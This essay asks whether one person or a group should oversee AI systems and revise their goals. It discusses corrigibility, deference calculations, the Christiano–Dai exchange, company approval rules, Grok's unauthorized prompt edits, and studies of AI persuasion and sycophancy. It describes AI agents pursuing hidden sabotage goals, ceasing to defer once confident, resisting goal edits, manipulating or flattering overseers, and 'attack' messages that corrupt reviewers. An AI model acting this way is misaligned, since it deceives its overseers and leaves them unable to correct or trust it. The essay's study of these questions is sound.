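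On all four tasks, the answer the models agreed on was more accurate than the average of their separate answers. On the sabotage task, the models read 50 records of an agent's work, half of which involved a hidden harmful goal. Discussion made their ratings of the harmful records more accurate, and the groups did not mistake any harmless record for a harmful one. Their football forecasts were about as good as betting market prices, even though the models had no news from the year before the tournament.

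Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in either task where the researchers tried it. The best single model was also significantly better than the mixed group in three of the four tasks. Google's model was best at estimating disks and forecasting football, and Anthropic's was best at judging papers. Nobody could have known in advance which model to trust, which is a good reason to use several, but a mayor who did know would do better to use that one alone.

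The panels of Claude Sonnet 4 fit this pattern. When the same researchers built panels of seven judges from different models and gave each judge a different background to play, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied panels differed in both models and backgrounds, so it isn't clear which helped.

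Some AI judges also tend to favor whichever argument comes first. In the same study, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. Five copies of the model would mostly make the same mistakes, so their combined vote would be little more reliable than one copy's.

Models from different companies can still resemble one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a system that advises on children's medical care, in which panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single AI judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians. When asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so any reasonable voting rule would have approved most of those answers.

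Physicians are an imperfect standard because they disagree with one another. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations showed only slight to fair agreement on which warnings mattered. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, but some may come from the different patients each has seen, which would make their votes more useful in a panel.

The best argument for AI judges is their knowledge. In the October 2026 experiments, five leading models given no instructions about what to believe were right between 79% and 96% of the time after the debate, compared with 58% for people who judged alone. The researchers suspect the answers were already in the models' training data. On questions like these, the mayor would do better to trust a good model than to give equal votes to several people who know less.

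An AI panel is much weaker when the models have all learned from the same incomplete records, as they might have about the city's night workers. In that case, a driver or a nurse could cast the one vote that doesn't share their blind spot. The experiments don't yet show how often this happens. In the closest attempt, one person held a discussion with two AI models, and the person's accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers had assigned the two models to opposite sides, so the models behaved more like debaters than colleagues looking for the right answer.

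### Which disagreements need a panel

One judge can settle a dispute without a vote if she can check the claim herself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how one person could do this when an argument is too long to verify in full. In its example, a conference organizer's AI system claims that a schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and compares each with the records. Each check that passes adds evidence for the claim, and one failure is enough to reject it.

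The method works if a false claim has a known chance of failing each check. If that chance is at least one half, even allowing for the organizer's mistakes, a false claim survives five checks at most about 3% of the time and ten checks less than 0.1% of the time. But if the organizer wrongly rejects 5% of good entries, a correct schedule survives five checks only 77% of the time and ten checks only 60%. More checks can therefore make one person very hard to fool, but that person will also reject many correct schedules. Zhang and colleagues proved limits of this kind and ran simulations with AI models, but they didn't test the method on people.

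The mayor can check only part of the forecast for the bus timetable. She can check how many passengers a bus holds and whether last year's figures match the system's claims, but not next year's ridership.

The mayor could use her confidence to sort the remaining disputes, deciding alone when she is very confident and sending the other cases to a panel. In the October 2026 study, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident. She should use this rule only after hearing both sides, because people who heard a single AI consultant also became much more confident but were right no more often.

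## Who may revise the goals

If the mayor misjudges the flood, the city will find out when a ward has no nurses, and if she trusts the wrong ridership forecast, it will find out from next year's passenger counts. If she replaces the goal of short average journeys with hourly service in every district, a mistake would be harder to detect, because people normally judge a decision by whether it served the goal, and here they disagree about the goal.

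Measurement cannot settle whether shorter journeys matter more than hourly buses in more districts, because choosing either as the measure of success assumes the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. Even if they do, there is no agreed way to check them, so developers cannot train an AI system on the answers as they can on working code.

A dispute about goals can be partly factual. If the mayor chose average journey time as the goal because she thought few people lived in the outlying districts, a census could prove her wrong. AI systems can supply the census data and point out that two of her goals conflict, but somebody still has to weigh one group's journeys against another's, as in the timetable dispute.

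### What happens if an AI may change its own goals

Suppose the mayor hands this decision to an AI system as well. The argument that she would then no longer be in charge goes like this:

1. To revise a goal, the AI needs some standard for telling better goals from worse ones.
2. If the mayor supplied the standard, such as "whatever leaves residents most satisfied", then that is her real goal, and the bus targets are only ways of reaching it.
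3. Somebody must be able to revise that standard too, since residents might report satisfaction for bad reasons. If the AI may do it, the AI needs a further standard, and the same question comes up again.
4. The chain ends either with a standard that people set and the AI may not change, or with one that the AI chose. If the AI chose it, the AI is the principal, whatever the mayor's title.

The last step is too quick, because the regress argument is about who has final authority over the goals. It allows an AI to draft new goals, and even to put them into effect for a while. A company's board can let the chief executive rewrite the strategy and still be in charge, because it can reverse the change and dismiss the executive. The mayor could likewise stay in charge while an AI revised the goals, if she could see, understand and undo each revision.

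But the mayor could lose the final say over the goals even if no one takes away her authority. The AI might sell the depots that the old timetable needed, leaving the city unable to afford to go back. Or it might explain its new goal so persuasively that she no longer wants to go back.

The argument also leaves open how many people should be at the end of the chain. Either one mayor or a city's voters could set the final standard.

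### What the overseer would want on reflection

Defenders of delegation could propose that the AI work out what the mayor would want if she knew all the facts and had time to think, and then pursue that. This is better than letting the AI pick its own standard, because the standard would still be hers even though the AI would apply it.

An AI that tries to satisfy human preferences it does not fully know has a reason to consult the person overseeing it only while it is unsure what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute on this point between two research groups. Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley favors this design. Such an AI lets people stop it, because their wish to stop it is evidence of what they prefer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the AI would stop deferring once it had learned all it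 could.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. An AI system is considering hourly service in every district. If the mayor would want that on reflection, the change is worth 10 points, and if she would not, it is worth −10. The AI puts the chance that she would want it at p. When it asks her, her answer matches her reflective wishes 90% of the time, and a refusal is worth 0. Its expected scores are

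act without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

ask first: 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1.

At p = 60%, asking scores 5 points and acting scores 2, so the AI asks. At p = 99%, acting scores 9.8 and asking 8.9, so it acts. The two scores are equal at 90%, so the AI stops asking once its confidence exceeds the mayor's reliability. She gets what she would have wanted if that confidence is justified, but if it isn't, she has lost the chance to say no.

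Designers might try to remove the AI's reason to hold on to its goals. An ordinary goal-seeking system would resist having its goals edited, because it would then do less to achieve its present ones. The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes a system that gives weight to satisfying both its present and its future goals, so that it can accept a change. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it in this way. Someone still has to choose how much weight each set of goals gets, so this design does not end the regress, though it might make the AI much easier to correct.

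### The exchange between Christiano and Dai

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, wanted an AI to help people think in the way they want to be helped, rather than act on its own theory of the overseer's deeper wishes. He defended this idea against the computer scientist Wei Dai in comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018).

Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a valet whose aging billionaire employer is writing a will. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by choosing which photos go on top. The problem is worse if the billionaire wants to give to charity, has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Almost any lesson would fit his present values, and each would lead to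 a different will. Armstrong concludes that an AI cannot stay under a person's control in such cases unless somebody first works out what the person values.

Christiano replied that he would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answered "to get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop, and it would. An AI that lied would have to keep its story consistent across many follow-up questions, and that would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong objected that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire to write his will.

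Dai's objection applied even to an honest AI. Suppose an AI openly says that, as it understands moral philosophy, the user should probably value X, offers to present the best arguments for and against, and answers every question honestly. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and it explains things so well that it is very convincing. The user could end up with the wrong values without anyone doing anything that Christiano's test would catch. Nothing would then push the user back, because the AI would be serving the new values.

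Christiano accepted that the AI should follow the current user, whose values may change. He thought AI should leave us no worse off than ordinary reflection would, but he was not hoping it would make moral mistakes impossible. He also doubted that AI would change people's values more than schooling, new kinds of work and weaker ties to family and religion had over recent centuries. Dai expected a larger effect, because most conversations between people might eventually pass through AI. He also feared that users would have little idea how they wanted their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies would shape them instead.

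By the end they disagreed more about the problem's urgency than about the problem itself. Christiano agreed that nobody yet knew how to prevent AI from causing such drift, but he ranked the problem well below building AI that tries to help. He also thought AI might be relatively better at tasks with quick feedback, and moral questions provide very little quick feedback.

Dai argued the point further with the researcher Rohin Shah in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai 2019). Shah expected careful overseers to worry about drift and to tell the AI to be cautious, for example by holding back questions that might distort their values until they understood the danger better. Dai answered that telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that was poor at philosophy would not help much. Shah saw no reason to expect AI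 to help less with philosophy than with technology, though he called his intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

If Shah is right, the mayor can hand much of the thinking to AI and keep only the final decision, but if Dai is right, that decision may mean little, since the AI will have shaped what she thinks. A second person could help by remembering what the mayor used to care about and asking what changed her mind, but not if both of them had talked to the same AI. The mayor could also do part of this alone by writing down her reasons whenever she sets a goal and rereading them before she changes it.

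Some people would object even if the AI always got the answer right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested, with great uncertainty, that future AI systems might distribute resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), written by someone who works on AI safety, compares this to a benevolent dictatorship and argues that a model's good character can never replace the democratic process. This objection is moral, so predicting more accurately what the mayor wants would not answer it.

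### A board that cannot rank its goals

If people must make the final decision on goals, a group has a difficulty that one person seems to avoid. Suppose a board of three runs a city's buses and must choose short journeys, hourly service everywhere, or low fares as its main goal.

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Short journeys | Hourly service | Low fares |
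| Bose | Hourly service | Low fares | Short journeys |
| Cole | Low fares | Short journeys | Hourly service |

Ames and Cole prefer short journeys to hourly service, so short journeys win that vote 2–1. Ames and Bose prefer hourly service to low fares, so hourly service wins 2–1. To be consistent, the board should then prefer short journeys to low fares, but Bose and Cole both prefer low fares. The board therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each member does.

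An AI system that took its goal from the latest vote could keep cycling through the same goals. A three-member transit board could replace short journeys with low fares, low fares with hourly service, and hourly service with short journeys, with two members favoring each change. The city would pay for three new timetables and return to its original goal.

The order of the votes also decides the result. If the board votes between two goals and then between the winner and the third, the goal that enters last wins. Anyone who knows the members' rankings and sets the agenda can therefore choose the city's goal. A board that lets an AI assistant set its agenda gives the assistant this power, which the board meant to keep.

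Such cycles may be rare. If all rankings were equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations for three members would produce one, or about 6%. The closest mathematics comes to an argument for a single principal is a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, which shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The theorem covers any rule that always turns individual rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how the members rank those two. Any such rule must always copy the same member's ranking.

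Arrow's theorem is not a very strong argument for letting one person revise the goals, because it requires the voting rule to work for every possible set of rankings. If the options lie along a scale, such as the share of the budget that goes to outlying districts, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favorite, majority votes among an odd number of members do not cycle, and the middle member's favorite wins. A board can often put its choice in this form, but not when its members care about different things, as Ames, Bose and Cole do.

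### Keeping the old goal, and changing one mind

A simpler answer is to keep the existing goal unless a large majority wants to replace it. Requiring more than two-thirds support prevents a cycle of three goals, in which the group replaces A with B, B with C, and then C with A. No member can favor all three changes, because that would mean preferring A to itself. Each member favors at most two, so the three changes cannot all get more than two-thirds support. Preventing a cycle of four goals requires more than three-quarters.

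On a board of three, a rule that requires more than two-thirds of the votes to change a goal requires all three. The original goal therefore stays until every member wants the same replacement, even if two of them have wanted hourly buses for years. This gives a great deal of power to whoever chose the first goal, and lets a member who benefits from that goal block reform indefinitely. The rule is useful when changing a goal quickly would be dangerous, but it makes a mistaken original goal hard to correct.

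A mayor who decides alone can also return to goals she had dropped. She may want short journeys in January, hourly service after visiting the outlying districts, low fares before an election, and short journeys again a year later. A person can even hold circular preferences at the same time. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. Some chose the larger prize when the odds were nearly equal, but the better odds when the odds differed a lot. In a series of gambles, they preferred each one to the next, but the last to the first.

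One person can resolve a conflict between goals faster than a board can, but her AI systems may then rebuild the bus network to serve a goal she set on a whim. She could guard against this with a waiting period of, say, thirty days before any new goal takes effect.

The waiting period is hard to enforce. If the mayor can cancel it whenever she likes, it does not bind her. If her AI systems enforce it against her, they follow what she wanted last month over what she wants today. Armstrong raises the same problem when he asks whether the valet should serve the billionaire as he is now or as he was in his prime. A clear rule that she set in advance makes this less troubling than letting the AI choose between her past and present wishes, but only if she cannot order the systems to forget the rule. Requiring a colleague's consent would solve the problem more simply, and would make the two of them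 a team.

### Who approves changes at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems already have to decide who may change the rules for those systems. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use layers of people, and riskier decisions require more approvals.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles the risk of severe harm from its models. When Anthropic adopted the policy in 2023, it required its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite requires both the board and the trust to approve decisions to go ahead that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. According to Anthropic's history of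 the policy, a later version lets the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps outside review of the company's risk reports.

OpenAI's arrangement gives one person more of the decision, though a team can overrule that person. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers similar risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same steps.

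Both policies govern how much danger a company will accept. The goals and character of Anthropic's models come from a different document, its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. When the people Claude answers to disagree on a question of safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's "official processes for decision-making". If someone inside the company tries to get around those processes, for example by training Claude without authorization, Claude should not treat that person's instructions as legitimate, and should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, Anthropic does not want Claude to deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

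This rule protects a procedure, which may or may not involve a group. If Anthropic officially gave its chief executive sole authority, a Claude that followed only this rule would obey one person. Anthropic separately tells Claude never to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. In effect, it asks Claude to refuse as some soldiers and officials would once have refused. This gives Claude a small share of the final authority, which is the problem raised in the regress argument, although Claude can only decline and cannot choose a goal.

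### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and has to make sure the company fixes any problems.

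The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies do not share a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In December the White House and the signatories agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and "aim to" have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

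None of these four layers decides what a model should pursue. An auditor can report that a model broke into a computer system it was supposed to leave alone, and the committee can demand a fix, but both take the company's goals as given. An independent committee may also depend on one person. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, one of the signatories, so he can replace the directors who sit on its committee.

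### When one person changed the instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in 2025 how easily one person can revise an AI system's instructions. In February, users of its chatbot, Grok, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review of such edits. It promised to add checks so that no employee could change the instructions without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the instructions.

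xAI already had a rule that edits needed review, so the failure was in enforcement. A requirement for two approvals protects a goal only if the software refuses an edit that has one. In July, after xAI had announced the new measures, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update to the bot's code that had left it too ready to echo extremist posts by users. Review by several people can stop a lone employee, but it cannot guarantee that the changes they approve are good ones.

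### A dispute over one founder's control

OpenAI's founders argued about sole control in 2017, while planning a for-profit company to pay for their research. Musk, then their largest funder, wanted to be chief executive and to have control at the start. He wrote that his control would "change quickly" and proposed a board that would grow to twelve members, or perhaps sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world.

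In September Ilya Sutskever, another founder, emailed Musk to object on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. In the same email, Sutskever asked Sam Altman, also a founder, why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks collapsed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. These emails became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when each side had an interest in which ones people read.

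Sutskever's objection makes sense only if he thought one person might be able to control such a system. If he had believed that running it took a team, he would have had much less to fear from Musk's shares and title. The dispute is therefore evidence that some founders thought sole control was wrong or dangerous, and slight evidence against the claim that it was impossible.

Company practice supports the same limited conclusion. Organizations that build powerful AI usually involve several people in changing the rules, but for reasons unrelated to whether one person could do the job. Investors want protection, regulators want somebody to answer their questions, and a second approver is an easy safeguard against a rogue employee. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, allows a board with a single director, so its law does not require a group to run a company. It does require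 every director to be a natural person, which stops a company from formally making an AI system its principal.

No company has compared one capable person with a group by giving both the same AI systems and the same decisions about goals. A company that did so would have no agreed measure of who had chosen better, though it could measure how often each reversed a decision or how many of the people affected accepted the result.

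### Limits set by society

Everyone who votes on a company's rules works for the company, sits on its board or was chosen to oversee it, and the public affected by its systems has no vote. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

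In November 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject and proposed two standards for AI developers to share. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and at the first threshold would look mainly at whether people can still monitor the model. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, and concludes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

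This would keep any single principal, including OpenAI's chief executive, from making the most consequential decision about goals. But OpenAI does not name a body that would make the decision for society, or explain how to settle it if countries disagree. Their governments could form a cycle as easily as Ames, Bose and Cole.

A limit on AI set relative to human ability would also have to specify which people it refers to. A group of specialists can follow more of what an AI system does than one mayor can, so a limit low enough for the mayor to keep up would be stricter than one set for the group. If society allowed AI to advance as far as a team could monitor, a lone overseer could not keep up.

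## Whether a lone overseer can be deceived, corrupted or lost

Even a mayor who could keep up with her AI systems would be a single point of failure. Anyone who wanted to control the city would need to mislead only her, and if she fell ill or died, nobody would have final authority.

### One message that turns every copy

In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Paul Christiano considered the risk that one of an overseer's many copies might go wrong by chance. He supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an overwhelming urge to watch the world burn. A group protects well against this, because several copies rarely go wrong at once. If three copies vote and each fails independently one time in a million, the majority fails about three times in a trillion.

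A copy might also receive what Christiano calls an attack, a message that makes its reader stop cooperating, such as blackmail or a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Voting doesn't help, because ten copies who read the same argument will all stop cooperating. The attack can also spread, since a corrupted copy writes replies that other copies read.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that adding copies raises the chance that one becomes corrupted. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of meeting an attack during a task, a tree of 100,000 copies has a 63% chance of meeting at least one.

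Several people would be harder to sway with a single message than one person, at least if the message exploits something personal. A threat to reveal the mayor's debts would not sway her deputy, but a good enough false argument might still persuade them both.

### Ten words at a time

Christiano proposed keeping any copy of the overseer from seeing enough to be corrupted. Suppose a bus manufacturer sends the mayor a 40-page complaint with a threat buried in it. The first copy of the mayor passes the document on without opening it. Other copies divide it into smaller and smaller pieces, until each copy answers a question about a few words, such as whether a phrase mentions brakes. The answers are equally short, so no copy reads the whole threat.

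This works only if the simplest message that can corrupt a person is more complicated than the simplest questions the copies have to answer. Christiano measured this by how many random questions someone could draw before hitting an attack. A person writing one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Deliberately searching for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often, so he thought people could test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contained one. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but did not know where between the two it would become unsafe.

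*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats these numbers as sizes for the list of inputs an overseer may see. On that reading, 10⁸ allows about 10 words of ordinary English and 10³⁰ about 38. Both limits shrink if the words can come in any combination, because ordinary English is predictable. Two words chosen freely from a 10,000-word vocabulary already make 10⁸ combinations. The numbers are Christiano's intuitions, and he had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every known danger. A less prepared overseer, such as a busy mayor, might be easier to corrupt.

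Showing each copy of the overseer only a small piece of the input takes away much of the overseer's judgment. If no copy sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the system may have no knowledge of French and only suggest a dictionary. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer". He thought the loss might be acceptable if the system learned to use outside help, such as human translators, but such help can also introduce attacks.

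Wei Dai objected that people have knowledge they can use only when they see the whole task. A mayor who reads a passenger's letter may notice that "thanks for the lovely walk home" is sarcastic, but a copy that sees only "the lovely walk" cannot. The scheme kept a person at the top for judgments like this one. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that the system would be learning rules that people had worked out instead of learning from people how to reason.

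Splitting work into small pieces also doesn't guarantee good behavior. In Christiano's example, one copy works out what the user wants and another works out which action would best achieve it. Both are trying to help, but together they act on an unchecked guess about what the user wants.

### How well AI persuades people

Overseers in 2026 read whole briefings, so ordinary persuasion is a more immediate worry than a rare corrupting message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted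 with an AI about a non-political topic.

The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person.

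The researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, but this did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

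The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The conversations that persuaded people most contained the most factual claims, true or not, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

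So the mayor might use a milder version of Christiano's remedy, limiting how much and how fast her AI systems write while still reading whole sentences. She could do this without a colleague, but she would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater.

AI's effect on opinions had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A waiting period before a change of goals would therefore give the effect some time to fade, though the study doesn't show how much would be gone after thirty days.

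The participants had less reason to resist than an overseer would. They were paid volunteers, they had little at stake, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is also much easier than getting them to betray their job. But it isn't clear that being on guard would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

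Participants whom Recchia and colleagues warned about an AI's mistakes still became more confident in its wrong answers. The researchers suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a system is competent, because otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. They also cite a review that found people defer to machines more when they are mentally overloaded, as a lone overseer often would be. An overseer might also talk to the same AI every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

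### Flattery

AI can also mislead an overseer by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. When 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid AI, those given the flattering one were more convinced they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the AI. The Brighter Side of News' *AI that agrees too much may be hurting human judgment* gives similar figures for a later version of the study with more than 2,400 participants.

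Conlon and Schwardmann got a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their leanings compared with people who decided without AI, probably because even a flattering AI mentioned things they had not considered. Instructing the AI to be more flattering weakened this benefit but didn't leave people more extreme than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% had expected AI to push people further toward their leanings.

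The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with candid AI, so their results don't show that a flattering adviser is worse than no adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI, and for most of the decisions they studied, a flattering adviser seems to have been at least as good as no adviser, and often better.

Flattery may do more harm by raising the mayor's confidence than by swaying any single choice. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who used an ordinary GPT model while trying to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers became slightly more confident as they went on. The paper describes flattery as biasing which evidence a person sees, so a mayor could check every fact in a flattering briefing, find them all true, and still be misled.

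Human colleagues may help correct an overseer's judgment. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and forecast better. The study covers only one company's share price, so I would not put much weight on it alone, but it supports giving an overseer human advisers, who don't need a veto.

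### Illness, death and succession

An overseer can also be lost. On March 1, 1953, Stalin lay for hours on the floor of his country house after a stroke, because his guards were afraid to enter without being called. Doctors did not reach him until the next morning. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in October 1919, his wife and his doctor hid how ill he was, and he remained president until March 1921.

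Incapacity is harder to handle than death because somebody has to declare it. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president who cannot do the job, and if the president objects, Congress decides. Nobody has that power over a single principal. If her AI systems tested her memory every month and stopped obeying when she failed, they would be deciding who was in charge.

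She could leave instructions for her absence, but each option has a drawback. If the systems stop when she dies, the city's buses stop too. If they keep pursuing her last goals, those goals will guide the city in conditions she never saw. Each new British prime minister accepts something similar by writing sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with orders in case an attack destroys the government. Naming a successor works better, but it gives the successor a motive to get rid of her.

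A more secure method divides the authority in advance. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. The table shows how such rules perform if each person has a 5% chance of being corrupted and a 10% chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

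| Approvals needed | Enough corrupted people to pass a bad order | Too few people available to act |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two people | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three people | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of five people | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Giving a lone overseer one colleague with a veto makes a bad order much less likely, but nearly doubles the chance that nobody can act. A larger group that needs only some of its members to agree does better on both counts. As with Condorcet's jury theorem, these results hold only if people fail independently.

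### One president and two-person crews

The United States has long combined a single decision-maker with two-person checks in its control of nuclear weapons. Only the president may order their use. The president may consult advisers but doesn't have to, and none of them can legally veto the order. The president uses a card of codes to prove their identity to the Pentagon, which sends the order to the crews. In a missile control capsule, two officers check the order against codes in a locked safe and then turn their switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both, and ordinarily a second crew in another capsule must also send the launch command.

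The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects against an officer who loses his mind, is bribed or steals a weapon. The president's codes protect against an impostor, but nothing in the procedure protects against a president who is drunk, mistaken or deranged. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

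Presidents first took this authority to keep it from the military. After Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and in 1948 he told his defense secretary that he would not let some lieutenant colonel decide when to drop one. Soviet missiles later added a second reason, because they could arrive in about thirty minutes, or less from a submarine, which might leave a president only a few minutes to decide. If two people had to agree, an enemy could prevent a response by killing or cutting off either one. Dwight Eisenhower was worried enough about commanders losing their president that he authorized some of them in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

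People below the president have sometimes tried to act as a check. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last defense secretary, later said he had told the military to consult him about unusual orders from the White House. In 2017 General John Hyten, who commanded the nuclear forces, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal and look for lawful alternatives. Neither had a right to veto an order.

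The argument about speed applies only to some decisions. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that when a president orders the first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general should certify that it is lawful. Under their proposal, a president responding to an attack could still act quickly. A city could divide its decisions the same way. The mayor could move buses during a flood without anyone else's approval, but would need a second approval to close a depot or change a goal, since those decisions can wait a week.

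### How colleagues fail

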